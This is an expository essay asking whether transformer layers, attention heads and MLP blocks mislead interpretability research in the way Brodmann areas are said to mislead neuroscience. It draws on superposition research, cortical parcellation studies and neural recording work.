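# Whether layers, attention heads and MLP blocks mislead interpretability as Brodmann areas are said to mislead neuroscience

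## Cortical areas, transformer parts and what makes a good unit of explanation

Neuroscientists usually study the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, by dividing it into regions. The best-known division dates from 1909, when the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew a map of numbered areas based on how stained cells looked. Researchers who study the insides of language models also divide the models into parts, but they take the parts from the model's design. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that engineers build as a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and an MLP block. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how, often explains a model by describing what these parts do, for example, that a certain head copies names or a certain layer recalls facts.

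Some neuroscientists argue that Brodmann areas are a poor guide to how the brain works, because functions cross their borders and different methods place those borders differently. Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks may be poor guides to how language models work for similar reasons, but this is an open question, and answering it requires cases from both fields.

Brodmann area 4 is a strip of cortex that controls movement. The map shows it as a single region, with a rear border separating it from the areas that handle touch. Brain scans of individual people show, as the stained cells did not, that regions for moving the foot, hand and mouth alternate along the strip with nodes of another network, the somato-cognitive action network. *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* (Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this network as a chain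 of connected action regions. The rear border is useful because it separates movement from touch, but anyone who treats area 4 as one unit will miss the alternation inside it.

A similar case is the well-known "name mover" attention head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and earlier researchers had traced this to name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the weights of such heads mathematically and found several overlapping subfunctions within a single head, only a few of which mattered for the task. The label "name mover" describes reasonably well what the head does on these sentences, but it leaves out much of what the head contains.

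### What counts as a cortical area

*Topographic organization of the cerebral cortex and brain cartography* (Eickhoff, Constable and Yeo, 2018) lists four criteria for the usual definition of a cortical area, which grew out of work on monkeys. An area should differ from its neighbours in function, meaning how its neurons respond. It should also differ in structure, meaning the size, density and layering of its cells (cytoarchitecture) and the arrangement of its insulated nerve fibres. It should have its own pattern of connections with other regions. Finally, it should contain a complete map of whatever it represents. In a visual area, for example, neighbouring points of the cortex represent neighbouring points of the scene.

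The primary visual cortex, V1, meets all four criteria. *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen and Glasser, 2018) calls it a "poster child". In macaque monkeys, a dense band of insulated fibres runs through V1, and its border is very sharp under several stains. V1 holds a precise map of the opposite half of the visual field. Many of its neurons respond to edges at one orientation or to movement in one direction, and it connects with 25 other cortical areas.

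V1 also makes the four criteria look more widely applicable than they are, because most of the experiments behind them took place in sensory cortex, especially the visual system. Eickhoff and colleagues point out that internal maps become hard to define further from the senses, where researchers give that criterion less weight. The classical definition also rests on two questionable assumptions. One is that an area is uniform inside and ends abruptly, although parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex change gradually and V1 itself has a fine internal pattern of stripes and blobs. The other is that structure, function and connections all change at the same place. They often do, but the agreement can be patchy even in visual cortex, where borders in the density of chemical receptors closely match borders in cell structure, but any given border shows up in only some of the receptors.

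Van Essen and Glasser avoid much of this problem with a looser definition, which requires an area to differ reliably from its neighbours in *one or more* of the four properties. This fits more of the cortex, including some higher visual areas of the mouse that have clear maps and connections but whose full outline anatomists cannot yet trace in the cell structure. However, a researcher who learns that a region is an area learns much less about it than if areas had to meet all four criteria. In particular, the researcher cannot safely guess the region's function from its structure. Van Essen and Glasser still hold that areas are central to understanding the cortex, as one level of organisation among many.

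### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The embeddings then pass through a series of transformer layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Most of the cortex has six layers, but those are layers of cells. Each transformer layer has a group of attention heads that act in parallel, followed by an MLP block. Every head and MLP block takes the current vectors as input and adds a vector of its own to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token that might come next.

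Since the parts only ever add, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, could write the residual stream as a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

They leave aside a rescaling step that comes before each part reads the stream, which complicates the algebra without changing the picture.

Attention heads move information between positions. The output of one head at position i is

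hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The matrix W_V squeezes the vector into the head's own working space, often only 64 or 128 dimensions wide, and W_O expands the result back to full size. The shares come from a second formula:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d)

The expression in brackets scores how relevant position j is to position i, and d is the width of the working space. Softmax turns position i's scores for itself and all earlier positions into positive shares that add up to 1.

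The two formulas split the head into two parts. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, or QK, determines where the head reads from, and the product W_O W_V, or OV, determines what it copies from there and how it writes the copy into the stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. In a suitable head, the QK part attends to "Sally", and the OV part copies "Sally" forward as the likely next word. This takes more than one head, because an earlier head must first have recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the previous word was "Aunt".

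Textbooks describe attention as stacking the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, which obscures how separate the heads are. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the product exactly equals a sum with one term per head. This is probably the best reason to treat the head as a unit, but it doesn't show how training distributes functions among the heads. Later parts of the network receive only the total, which is the same whether one head outputs a whole vector or two heads each output half of it, so the sum itself doesn't confine a function to a single head.

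Much the same is true of layers. Whatever a part adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later part cancels it, so a head in an early layer can feed one in a late layer directly. Elhage and colleagues call these long-range links "virtual weights" and compute them by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. The word "layer" is misleading because it suggests a production line, where each station handles only what the previous one passes on.

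The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get the activity of a set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the residual stream. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP blocks than with attention heads, and mostly studied models without MLP blocks. Five years later, Sawant and Krejčí still count these blocks among the hardest parts of a transformer to interpret.

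### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", whichever part of the network represents it. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that arise inside it as it runs. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them, and the definition remains somewhat unsettled.

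If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a two-dimensional space could hold only two features. Networks can fit in more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from a single point in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, can represent three features. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature, by measuring how far the vector extends along the arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5.

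If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. A network that sets negative readings to zero, as a common nonlinear function does, recovers the correct values of 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5, so the network detects the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, every reading is zero, and the information is lost. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions if they seldom occur together.

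Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in small networks that they trained to compress artificial features and restore them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually all active represented only the two most important. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them at overlapping angles. When the five features were rare and equally important, their directions formed a regular pentagon. The experiments prove that superposition can happen, but the researchers said it was very unclear how far the results would carry over to real networks.

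Suppose the plane's horizontal axis is one neuron, its vertical axis is another, and arrow A points along the horizontal. The horizontal neuron's activation is then 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. Its activity depends on all three features, which may be unrelated, and examining that neuron alone cannot separate them. A neuron, head or other unit that serves several unrelated functions in this way is called polysemantic.

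Research on these questions often uses ablation and sparse autoencoders. Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary.

### The habit of explaining by parts

Plenty of current work assumes that the architectural parts are meaningful units. *HydraHead* (2026), which proposes a way to mix different kinds of attention in one model, calls heads "meaningful and well-studied functional units". It cites earlier work by Voita and colleagues, who identified three specialised types of head and could delete most of the others with almost no loss in quality. This is good evidence that heads differ in importance, but weaker evidence that each important head has one function,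 because a head with several useful functions would also survive the pruning.

Ahmad and colleagues criticise methods for finding circuits, the sets of parts and connections said to carry out a behaviour. They write that these methods treat heads and MLP blocks "as atomic units of computation" and usually test a part by ablating or replacing all of it. Such a method cannot pick out half a head, so researchers who use it will find circuits made of whole heads whether or not the network's computation is divided that way.

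*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists heads, neurons, directions and circuits as rival units of analysis and warns that analyses built on wrong assumptions about a network's basic units "will be doomed". It proposes a unit that combines two vectors, one for an item and one for the item's role. The warning seems too strong. Brodmann area 4 is a flawed unit, but a surgeon who knows where it ends knows something true about movement and touch. A bad unit can support some good explanations, which is partly why it is hard to give up.

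*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, makes the fullest case against treating architectural components as units of explanation. It argues that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components". Single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads are polysemantic too, and their attention patterns can mislead anyone who reads them as explanations. Some studies suggest that a representation may extend over several layers, and the review takes experiments that edit one layer at a time as evidence that a layer is too coarse a unit.

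These reasons do not all support dividing the model into smaller units. According to the review, a single neuron or head does too many things. Layers also have a second problem, because a single representation may be spread across several of them. Smaller units would help with the first problem but not the second, and might make the second worse. The review is also more tentative about layers ("some work even suggests") than about neurons, for which it cites a decade of findings.

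Sharkey and colleagues write that early studies of single artificial neurons "paid homage" to the neuron doctrine, the view that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Neuroscientists, too, later found cells that respond to mixtures of things. But the neuron doctrine is about cells, and a head or a layer is much larger, with many thousands of weights and room for considerable internal organisation. In that respect it is more like a region of cortex.

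### Four questions to put to a unit

The criteria for a cortical area do not transfer well to transformers. An attention head has its own weights and exact boundaries by design, so it meets the structural criterion before anyone has studied it. Questions about what a unit explains transfer better, and four are useful here.

One test of a unit is whether it does one thing. Constable (2026) writes in *Structure–function relationships across scales* that the tens of millions of neurons in a region on a typical brain map "do not all do the same thing". But it is hard to say what counts as one thing. V1 contains about a thousand repeating modules in each half of the brain, each of which analyses its own small patch of the visual field. Few neuroscientists would break up V1 for that reason, because the modules do the same kind of work. A description can also be too broad, as "processes language"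 is vague enough to fit any attention head in any language model. A fair test is to choose a description first and then look for occasions when the unit is active for some other reason.

Whether a unit has only one function is a separate question from whether that function is confined to the unit, since several units can share a job. Gordon and colleagues report that small patches of cortex work together in chains, and that the patches in a single chain lie in areas with different cytoarchitecture. Transformer components can easily share a function because they add their outputs to the same residual stream. Shared functions are also easy to miss. If four heads do the same job and a researcher ablates one, the other three may compensate, and the researcher may conclude that the ablated head did nothing.

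When independent ways of dividing a system agree on a border, that border probably reflects something in the system and not just in the method. Gordon and colleagues write that maps of the brain based on function and maps based on cell structure have only ever matched reasonably well in the primary sensory and motor cortex, and match especially badly in the frontal lobes. Constable adds that no species yet has a consensus atlas. Even for macaques, whose brains anatomists know in great detail, at least six atlases are in common use. In transformer research, methods that agree may not be independent. Two circuit-finding methods that both ablate whole heads will tend to agree about heads, but because both start from heads, their agreement is no evidence that the head is the right unit. A better check would come from a method that does not start from the architecture, such as one that searches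 for features and only afterwards identifies which parts contain them.

The most practical question about a boundary is whether it predicts what an intervention will do. The brain gives rather poor evidence on this, because strokes follow the blood vessels rather than the borders of cortical areas, and doctors can assess the damage only after the rest of the brain has begun to adapt, as Eickhoff and colleagues note. A researcher with a language model can delete exactly one head, rerun the same sentence and compare the results. Such an experiment can show that a unit is useful even if it does badly on every other question. An engineer pruning heads to shrink a model needs to know what happens when a given head is removed, and for that purpose a head with five unrelated functions is a perfectly good unit.

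## Brodmann's map and the dispute over what it shows

Korbinian Brodmann examined slices of brain under a microscope. He used the Nissl stain, a dye that colours the bodies of nerve cells but not their long fibres, so the cortex appears as a stack of bands whose cells differ in size and density. He drew a border wherever the pattern of bands changed. The change is abrupt at the edge of V1 but often subtle elsewhere, and he had only his own eye to judge it by.

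The human map has 43 areas, with labels that run from 1 to 52. *EEG source localization using a sparsity prior based on Brodmann areas* (2014) explains that Brodmann skipped 12 to 16 and 48 to 51 because he could not identify those areas in people, although they are well developed in other mammals. He examined more than 60 species and wanted a general comparative theory of the cortex. Later writers give different counts of the human areas. Van Essen and Glasser give 47, and *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* gives 52, which is the highest label, not the number of areas.

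Brodmann and his contemporaries assumed that differences in form reflected differences in function. According to *The Comparative Neurology of Neocortical Gyration and the Quest for Functional Specialization*, they left later physiologists and clinicians to find out which function belonged to which area. The assumption was reasonable, because nineteenth-century physicians such as Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke had already linked damage to particular parts of the brain with the loss of particular language abilities. But Brodmann's evidence was about cells, and he could test the assumption in only a few places, such as V1.

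Other anatomists produced very different maps. Alfred Campbell's had 14 areas and Grafton Elliot Smith's had 50. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas published one with 107 in 1925, and Cécile and Oskar Vogt arrived at about 200. The Vogts' total might differ because they studied insulated nerve fibres instead of cell bodies, but von Economo and Koskinas studied cell bodies, as Brodmann did, and found more than twice as many areas as he had. Everyone judged borders by eye, and the folds of the cortex vary a good deal from one brain to the next, so nobody had a way to settle which map was right.

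Brodmann's numbers became the standard labels anyway, largely because of brain scanning. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, shows active spots in a living brain, and researchers needed names for those spots. At first they transferred them to a three-dimensional version of Brodmann's map by Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux, according to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*. A paper could then report a spot in the left frontal lobe as activity in "BA 44", though nobody had examined that volunteer's cells. *Secrets of the Brain* (2019) notes that the borders in any individual brain can be found only by examining the tissue, so a scan gives the Brodmann area only approximately.

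The 2014 EEG paper shows how Brodmann's map can influence a study's results. EEG records electrical activity at the scalp, and many different patterns of activity inside the brain could produce the same recording. The paper's method chooses among them by favouring patterns confined to a few Brodmann areas. The paper acknowledges that no precise map groups neurons by function, and says it uses Brodmann's because it is the best known and most widely accepted. Such a method will tend to find activity that fits Brodmann areas even when the real activity does not.

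Few people now defend every line Brodmann drew, but *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) defends the principle behind them, that reproducible differences in structure mark out areas and matter for function. The dispute is mostly about how much these differences matter.

### Too large and too small

Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, thinks that the maps have done real harm. In *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps*, Hayden (2022) argues against what Hayden calls the arealization hypothesis, the belief that the borders between areas are the most important feature of how the cortex organises its functions. Hayden does not deny that areas exist, but writes that even true maps are "far from the whole truth".

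On this account, areas are too large because a single area contains parts that do different things. Hayden's laboratory divided the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, according to its connections. The subregions did not follow the borders in cell structure, and they differed in function at least as much as neighbouring areas do. Face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond to faces, are also smaller than the areas on traditional maps. Other functions belong to a single cell layer or cell type, which a map of the surface cannot show.

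Areas are also too small, because much of the cortex's organisation extends over many of them. In the prefrontal cortex, the information that neurons carry differs in degree rather than kind, changing gradually from the lower surface to the upper one. Networks such as the default mode network connect areas that lie far apart, and a map of borders doesn't show those networks. *Converging cortical axes* (Wagstyl and Raznahan, 2025) discusses an even broader pattern, in which maps of activity from brain scans and microscopic features of cells both vary along one axis, from sensory regions to association regions, which are further from the senses. This is good evidence that areas are not the only level of organisation, but it is not evidence against areas, because the cortex can vary along an axis overall and still change abruptly at the borders between areas.

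Hayden's deeper objection is that most maps are based on the wrong property. A neuron's response is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, so its function depends largely on what connects to it and much less on how the surrounding tissue looks when stained. A map of connections would therefore be a better guide to function. Anatomists do not yet know enough to draw a coherent one, but Hayden expects it to differ a lot from the maps based on cells.

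There is good evidence that connections shape function. *Connectivity Fingerprints* (Mars, Passingham and Jbabdi, 2018) describes a study that scanned children before and after they learned to read. Before they could read, the region that later preferred written words showed no preference between letters and faces, but the pattern of connections in that part of the cortex already predicted where the preference for words would appear. Connections can also correct a guess about a region's function that was based on its position. Researchers had thought the extrastriate body area, which responds to pictures of bodies, was purely perceptual, partly because it lies among regions that recognise objects. Later scans found it active when people considered their own posture when planning a movement, even with nothing to look at, and its connections resemble those of regions that guide action.

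Hayden's prediction about the maps is less secure. Mars and colleagues report that where researchers could compare borders based on connections with existing borders based on cells, the overlap was high. The agreement probably varies by region. Gordon and colleagues report a poor match in the frontal lobes, which suggests that cell-based maps are least reliable in the prefrontal cortex, where Hayden thinks they do the most damage.

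### The search for each area's own function

A map of numbered regions leads researchers to ask what each region is for, which Hayden argues is often the wrong question. Two areas can differ without either having a function the other lacks, since both might take part in the same five functions to different degrees. A researcher who looks only for what is unique to each area will report the small differences and miss the much larger overlap.

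Hayden's main example is economic choice, such as an animal's choice between two rewards. Early theories assigned evaluating the options, comparing them, selecting one and monitoring the result to separate regions. Later work found that most prefrontal regions take part in all of these steps, and recordings from hundreds of neurons at once have since shown a similar sharing of functions across much of the brain. Hayden argues that the sensible response would have been to ask how groups of neurons compare two options. Instead, the field looked harder for subtle differences between regions.

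Research habits can also make a wrong label self-confirming. Many neuroscientists associate the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, with detecting and resolving conflict, for example between two competing responses. The region does show such effects, so people who study conflict study it there. People who study something else avoid the region, because they would have to show that conflict does not explain their results. Even if every experiment is sound, after some years most of what is known about the region concerns conflict, which Hayden believes is a small part of what it does. Hayden explains how a mistaken functional map could survive but does not measure how common this pattern is, so the case that the present map is mistaken is weaker.

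The list of functions may also be at fault. In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn’t Think the Way You Think It Does* (2021), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett calls familiar categories such as perception and memory "poor guides" to the brain's structure. Textbooks associate memory with the hippocampus, but memory also requires other parts of the brain, and the hippocampus takes part in much besides memory. If "memory" does not name one kind of process in the brain, no division of the brain will match it. A poor match between areas and named functions is evidence against the areas only if the names correspond to real kinds of process. Hayden agrees that the categories mislead and thinks science should eventually drop them, but would keep them for now, since researchers can revise a term such as "working memory" as they learn more.

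Hayden instead recommends a function-first approach, in which researchers start with something the brain does and ask how it does it. The answer may or may not be a single area. Hayden argues that research on attention went well because the field spent little time looking for the brain's attention area and a lot of time studying how attention changes the activity of neurons. Hayden also suggests studying artificial neural networks for general principles of distributed computation. An interpretability researcher who picks an attention head and asks what it is for is taking the structure-first approach that Hayden warns against.

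Hayden accepts that V1 and the primary motor cortex obviously have different functions, and that areas are a good starting point for a functional map. Knowing where the motor cortex is has led to promising prosthetic devices, and identifying the auditory cortex has led to potential treatments for hearing problems. In *The Dangers of Cortical Brain Maps*, the journal version of the essay, Hayden (2023) writes that dividing the cortex by its cells "has greatly helped" neuroscientists. The remaining dispute is whether the area should be the default unit for explaining cognition, particularly in the prefrontal cortex.

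### What the defenders claim

Van Essen and Glasser hold that each area has its own local circuitry and long-distance connections, which together let it perform a unique set of computations. This claim differs from the one Hayden attacks, because computations in this sense are distinct from cognitive functions such as choosing between two rewards. Using signals about small patches of the scene to work out which way something is moving is a computation, and it could be useful for many functions. Van Essen and Glasser expect an area to belong to several overlapping networks and to do part of the work in each.

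The finding that many prefrontal areas take part in economic choice is therefore consistent with their position, because each area might be contributing something different. This is a strength of the position, but the claim that an area computes something of its own is very hard to test unless somebody can state what it computes.

Researchers can say what some areas do. The middle temporal area, or MT, is a small visual area in monkeys, with about 3% of the surface area of V1. It has heavy fibre insulation, a direct input from one sublayer of V1 and a slightly disorderly map of half the visual field. A very high proportion of its neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. When experimenters disabled MT with chemicals or stimulated it electrically, they found evidence that it plays a role in seeing motion, judging depth and following a moving target with the eyes. This evidence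 is much stronger than a correlation in a brain scan because the experimenters intervened on the area itself.

Brodmann's map does not mark MT. It shows the first two visual areas surrounded by a single ring, area 19. Since the 1970s researchers have replaced the ring with a mosaic of smaller areas, of which MT is the best defined. Brodmann also reused numbers across species, and the same number can cover different territory in each. His area 18 roughly matches the second visual area, V2, in humans, but in macaques it is much wider than V2. Someone can be convinced that cortical areas exist and still think that Brodmann put many of them in the wrong place.

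There is also support from outside the sensory regions. *Cytoarchitecture, probability maps, and functions* concerns the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, two neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe. The researchers separated them by cell structure, using a statistical method instead of judging by eye. They then compared the resulting maps with a large collection of published scan results and found that the two areas also differed in function. Because they had already drawn the borders from the cells, they could not have adjusted them to fit the functions.

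If an area's circuitry suits it to certain computations, it should not easily take up different ones. *Against cortical reorganisation* reviews the best-known studies behind many neuroscientists' belief that areas do take up new work, as the visual cortex is said to do in blind people. The review counts an area as reorganised only if it responds to a new input, changes what it computes locally, and passes on the result in a way that guides behaviour. None of the studies convincingly met all three conditions. The review also cites cochlear implants in people born deaf as a sign that auditory cortex keeps its original function through years without sound. This supports the defenders on sensory and motor cortex, but it is much weaker evidence that neighbouring prefrontal areas have computations of their own.

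### How the 180-area map was made and tested

*A Multi-modal Parcellation of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Glasser, Coalson, Van Essen and colleagues, 2016) combined several measures to divide each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. It used scans of 210 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-mapping effort. The scans gave the thickness of the cortex, an estimate of the insulation around its nerve fibres, and its activity during seven tasks. Scans taken at rest gave its functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different places rises and falls together. For some areas, the resting scans also revealed internal maps.

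Averaging 210 brains blurs the map if the same area lies in a different place in each. Most earlier studies had aligned brains by their folds, but areas follow the folds only loosely in much of the cortex. Glasser and colleagues used the folds for a rough first alignment, then matched the brains by myelin and resting activity, which follow the areas more closely.

A computer then calculated how steeply each measure changed across the cortex. A border between two areas should appear as a ridge, a line where a measure changes quickly. In nearly all cases the team required overlapping ridges in at least two independent measures, and similar ridges in the other half of the brain. Two neuroanatomists, Glasser and Van Essen, removed artefacts, drew the first version of each border and chose the most informative measures. An algorithm then adjusted each border to fit those measures. Of the 180 areas,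 83 matched areas that earlier researchers had reported and 97 were new.

Three quite different measures give nearly the same outline for area 55b, a small region of the frontal lobe, and this agreement is hard to attribute to chance. The area has less insulation (myelin) around its nerve fibres than its neighbours on three sides. It responds strongly when people listen to stories, and that response changes steeply all the way round its edge. Its functional connections also differ from those of the two eye-movement areas above and below it.

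Testing the borders on the same brains used to draw them would have been circular, so Glasser and colleagues used a second group of 210 people, none of whom had family members in the first. At 96% of the borders, at least two kinds of measure differed by more than one standard deviation between the two sides. The team also trained a program to recognise each area from its combination of measures. Across all areas and people in the new group, it detected 96.6% of the areas, though it found the hardest one in only about three-quarters of individuals. Maps of the two groups had an overlap score of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Two maps of the same person from separate scanning sessions agreed less well, with a median score of 0.72.

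This is strong evidence that the borders are not accidents of one sample, but weaker evidence that 180 areas are the right way to divide the cortex. The program had learned those areas from the first group, so its success shows that the pattern recurs in new people, but another division might recur at least as well. A difference between the two sides of a border also doesn't prove that the border is sharp, because a gradual change across the cortex would produce a difference too. The ridges are better evidence of sharpness.

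In 9 of the first 210 volunteers, area 55b was higher than in the standard layout, and in 12 it was in two pieces, with the eye-movement areas meeting between them. Van Essen and Glasser later wrote that some people may lack certain areas or have extra ones. They also regard 180 as a minimum, because better scans will probably split some of the areas further.

The strip of cortex that controls movement and handles touch shows how much the final map depends on judgement. Glasser and colleagues found borders running along the strip, such as the rear border of area 4, and borders running across it, which separate the zones for the face, the hand and arm, the trunk and the leg. They treated the first set as borders between areas and the second as divisions within areas. Other researchers would count each body-part zone as a separate area. Van Essen and Glasser reply that the circuitry and computations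 are similar all along area 4, while movement and touch involve very different signals. This is a good argument, but it relies on evidence about computation, because the scans alone gave both sets of borders and did not determine which mattered more.

### Is the disagreement only noise?

Defenders of cortical areas can explain much of the disagreement between parcellations by pointing out that most use a single imperfect measure, and some of the disagreement is certainly error. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* discusses an attempt to find visual areas from functional connectivity alone, which placed the border of V1 correctly in one intensively scanned person. When researchers averaged such maps over several people, the averages missed some true borders of the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 and added false ones. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human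 Brain Near Birth* reports that in newborns, reliable individual maps can cover about 90% of the cortical surface, but reliable group averages only about 50%. One baby's map, tested on another baby, usually did no better than chance.

Anatomists also disagree about where to stop dividing. Published maps of the macaque cortex range from 91 areas to 161. The 161-area map counts some transitional strips as separate areas, while the 91-area map leaves area 3 whole, although most anatomists now split it in two. Better microscopes would not settle this, because anatomists may see the same tissue and still count differently. Automation has not removed the problem. *CytoNet* (2025) trained a neural network on images of human brain cells and used its output to divide two frontal regions automatically, but the criteria for choosing the number of subdivisions did not yield a single number across regions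 and brains.

Two measures can also give different results because they track different things. The hand parts of the movement and touch areas are active together whenever a person uses the hand, so a map based on functional connectivity may put them in one region. Yet one part carries commands for movement, another carries touch and a third carries information about limb position. Van Essen and Glasser conclude that correlated activity does not show that two places do the same work. They also warn, fairly, against treating "anatomical" and "functional" maps as two unrelated divisions of the cortex. But the hand example also supports Hayden, because the grouping by body part is real and helps predict which places will be active together, and a map of areas does not show it.

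Different measures agree on the edge of V1, and noise cannot explain that agreement. Disagreement elsewhere in the cortex does not weaken this evidence, so it cannot show that the cortex has no areas.

In the association cortex, though, noise is becoming a less convincing explanation for the mismatch between function and cell structure. Gordon and colleagues write that they and others had blamed the mismatch on the limits of brain scans, so they expected better data to reduce it. When they mapped individuals in great detail, it grew. Their evidence comes largely from functional connectivity, so the objection from the hand example applies to some of it. But the result is harder to dismiss because they had shared the defenders' expectation. For now, a Brodmann number in the frontal lobe is reasonable evidence about the cells at that spot but poor evidence about what they do.

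## Neural recordings and brain scans that cross the mapped borders

Functional connectivity is inferred from changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of what neurons do. Electrodes record neurons' firing directly. In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice, about half of them in the prefrontal cortex, and compared their firing with the borders that anatomists had drawn from cell structure.

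### Mouse neurons sorted by how they fire

The mice heard a short tone every 5 to 10 seconds. The researchers took the three seconds before each tone as a sample of spontaneous activity and described each neuron's firing with three numbers. One was the firing rate. Another, burstiness, depends on the gaps between a neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which it signals. If μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, then

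B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

A neuron that fires at perfectly regular intervals has a σ of zero and a burstiness of −1. For random firing, σ equals μ and burstiness is 0. Neurons that fire in bursts have values closer to 1. The remaining number, memory, is the correlation between each gap and the next. It is positive if short gaps tend to follow short ones.

The width of a neuron's spikes is a fair indication of whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Le Merre and colleagues excluded 862 neurons with spikes of intermediate width and, of the remaining 23,386, concentrated on the 19,186 that were probably excitatory. An algorithm arranged these on a grid so that neurons with similar firing lay close together, and a second algorithm divided the grid into eight categories, such as "slow and regular" or "slow and bursty". The categories are rough, but when the researchers split each session into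 blocks, about 57% of neurons stayed in the same category from one block to the next, compared with 18% expected by chance.

To build the map, the team divided the 11 anatomical subregions of the prefrontal cortex into 42 smaller regions, each with about 200 neurons and none crossing an anatomical border. They identified which categories were unusually common in each region by comparing the real counts with 1,000 random reshufflings. Then they grouped regions with similar mixtures of categories into modules, ignoring which subregion each came from. If cell structure determined how neurons fire, the pieces of one subregion should have ended up in the same module.

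This happened in the infralimbic area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Most other modules extended across anatomical borders or appeared in several separate places. Responses to the tones did not follow the borders either. The team also analysed recordings that other laboratories had made while mice chose which way to turn a wheel. Neurons whose firing depended on the upcoming choice were concentrated in one continuous territory that no earlier map had marked. It included the middle of the secondary motor area, the frontal pole and the front parts of three more subregions.

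Le Merre and colleagues conclude that "connectivity, rather than cytoarchitecture, shapes" activity in the prefrontal cortex. They use a hierarchy from earlier work, which traced the connections of single neurons and ranked small prefrontal regions by their inputs and outputs. Regions higher in the hierarchy had more neurons that fired slowly and regularly, and more choice neurons. Firing patterns showed no clear relationship to hierarchy across the anatomical subregions of the prefrontal cortex.

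The evidence against cell structure is stronger here than the evidence for connectivity. The correlation between hierarchy and choice neurons was 0.48, so hierarchy accounts for about 23% of the variation between regions. Nobody changed the connections to see whether the firing would change. A correlation is also harder to detect across 11 subregions than across the 30 or more small regions in the other comparison. The deep cell layers, which mainly send output, supplied 95% of the cortical neurons, so the upper layers could follow the borders more closely.

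The maps of spontaneous firing, tone responses and choice overlapped only partly, so the recordings did not produce a single better map either. Choice neurons tended to fire fast, but they were common in areas rich in neurons that fire slowly and regularly. Two populations with different properties therefore share the same stretch of cortex, and no border on the surface could separate them.

At a coarser scale, location did predict firing. Slow, regular neurons were unusually common in most of the prefrontal cortex, while bursty ones were common in the thalamus and hippocampus. A second set of recordings gave very similar profiles. Knowing that a neuron is in the prefrontal cortex allows a reasonable guess about its firing, but knowing the exact subregion often adds little.

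### Which signals spread across the brain

The wheel-turning data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories trained mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, while a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a short wait. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice with 699 probes. The main analyses cover 62,857 clearly separated neurons in 201 regions.

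In nearly every region, a simple statistical model could tell from activity in the 200 milliseconds after the feedback whether the mouse had received water. A similar model could estimate the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions.

Activity related to the coming choice was also widespread. The researchers controlled for what the mouse saw and found that, in the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, about 4% of all neurons fired differently for left and right turns. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and many cortical areas had weaker ones.

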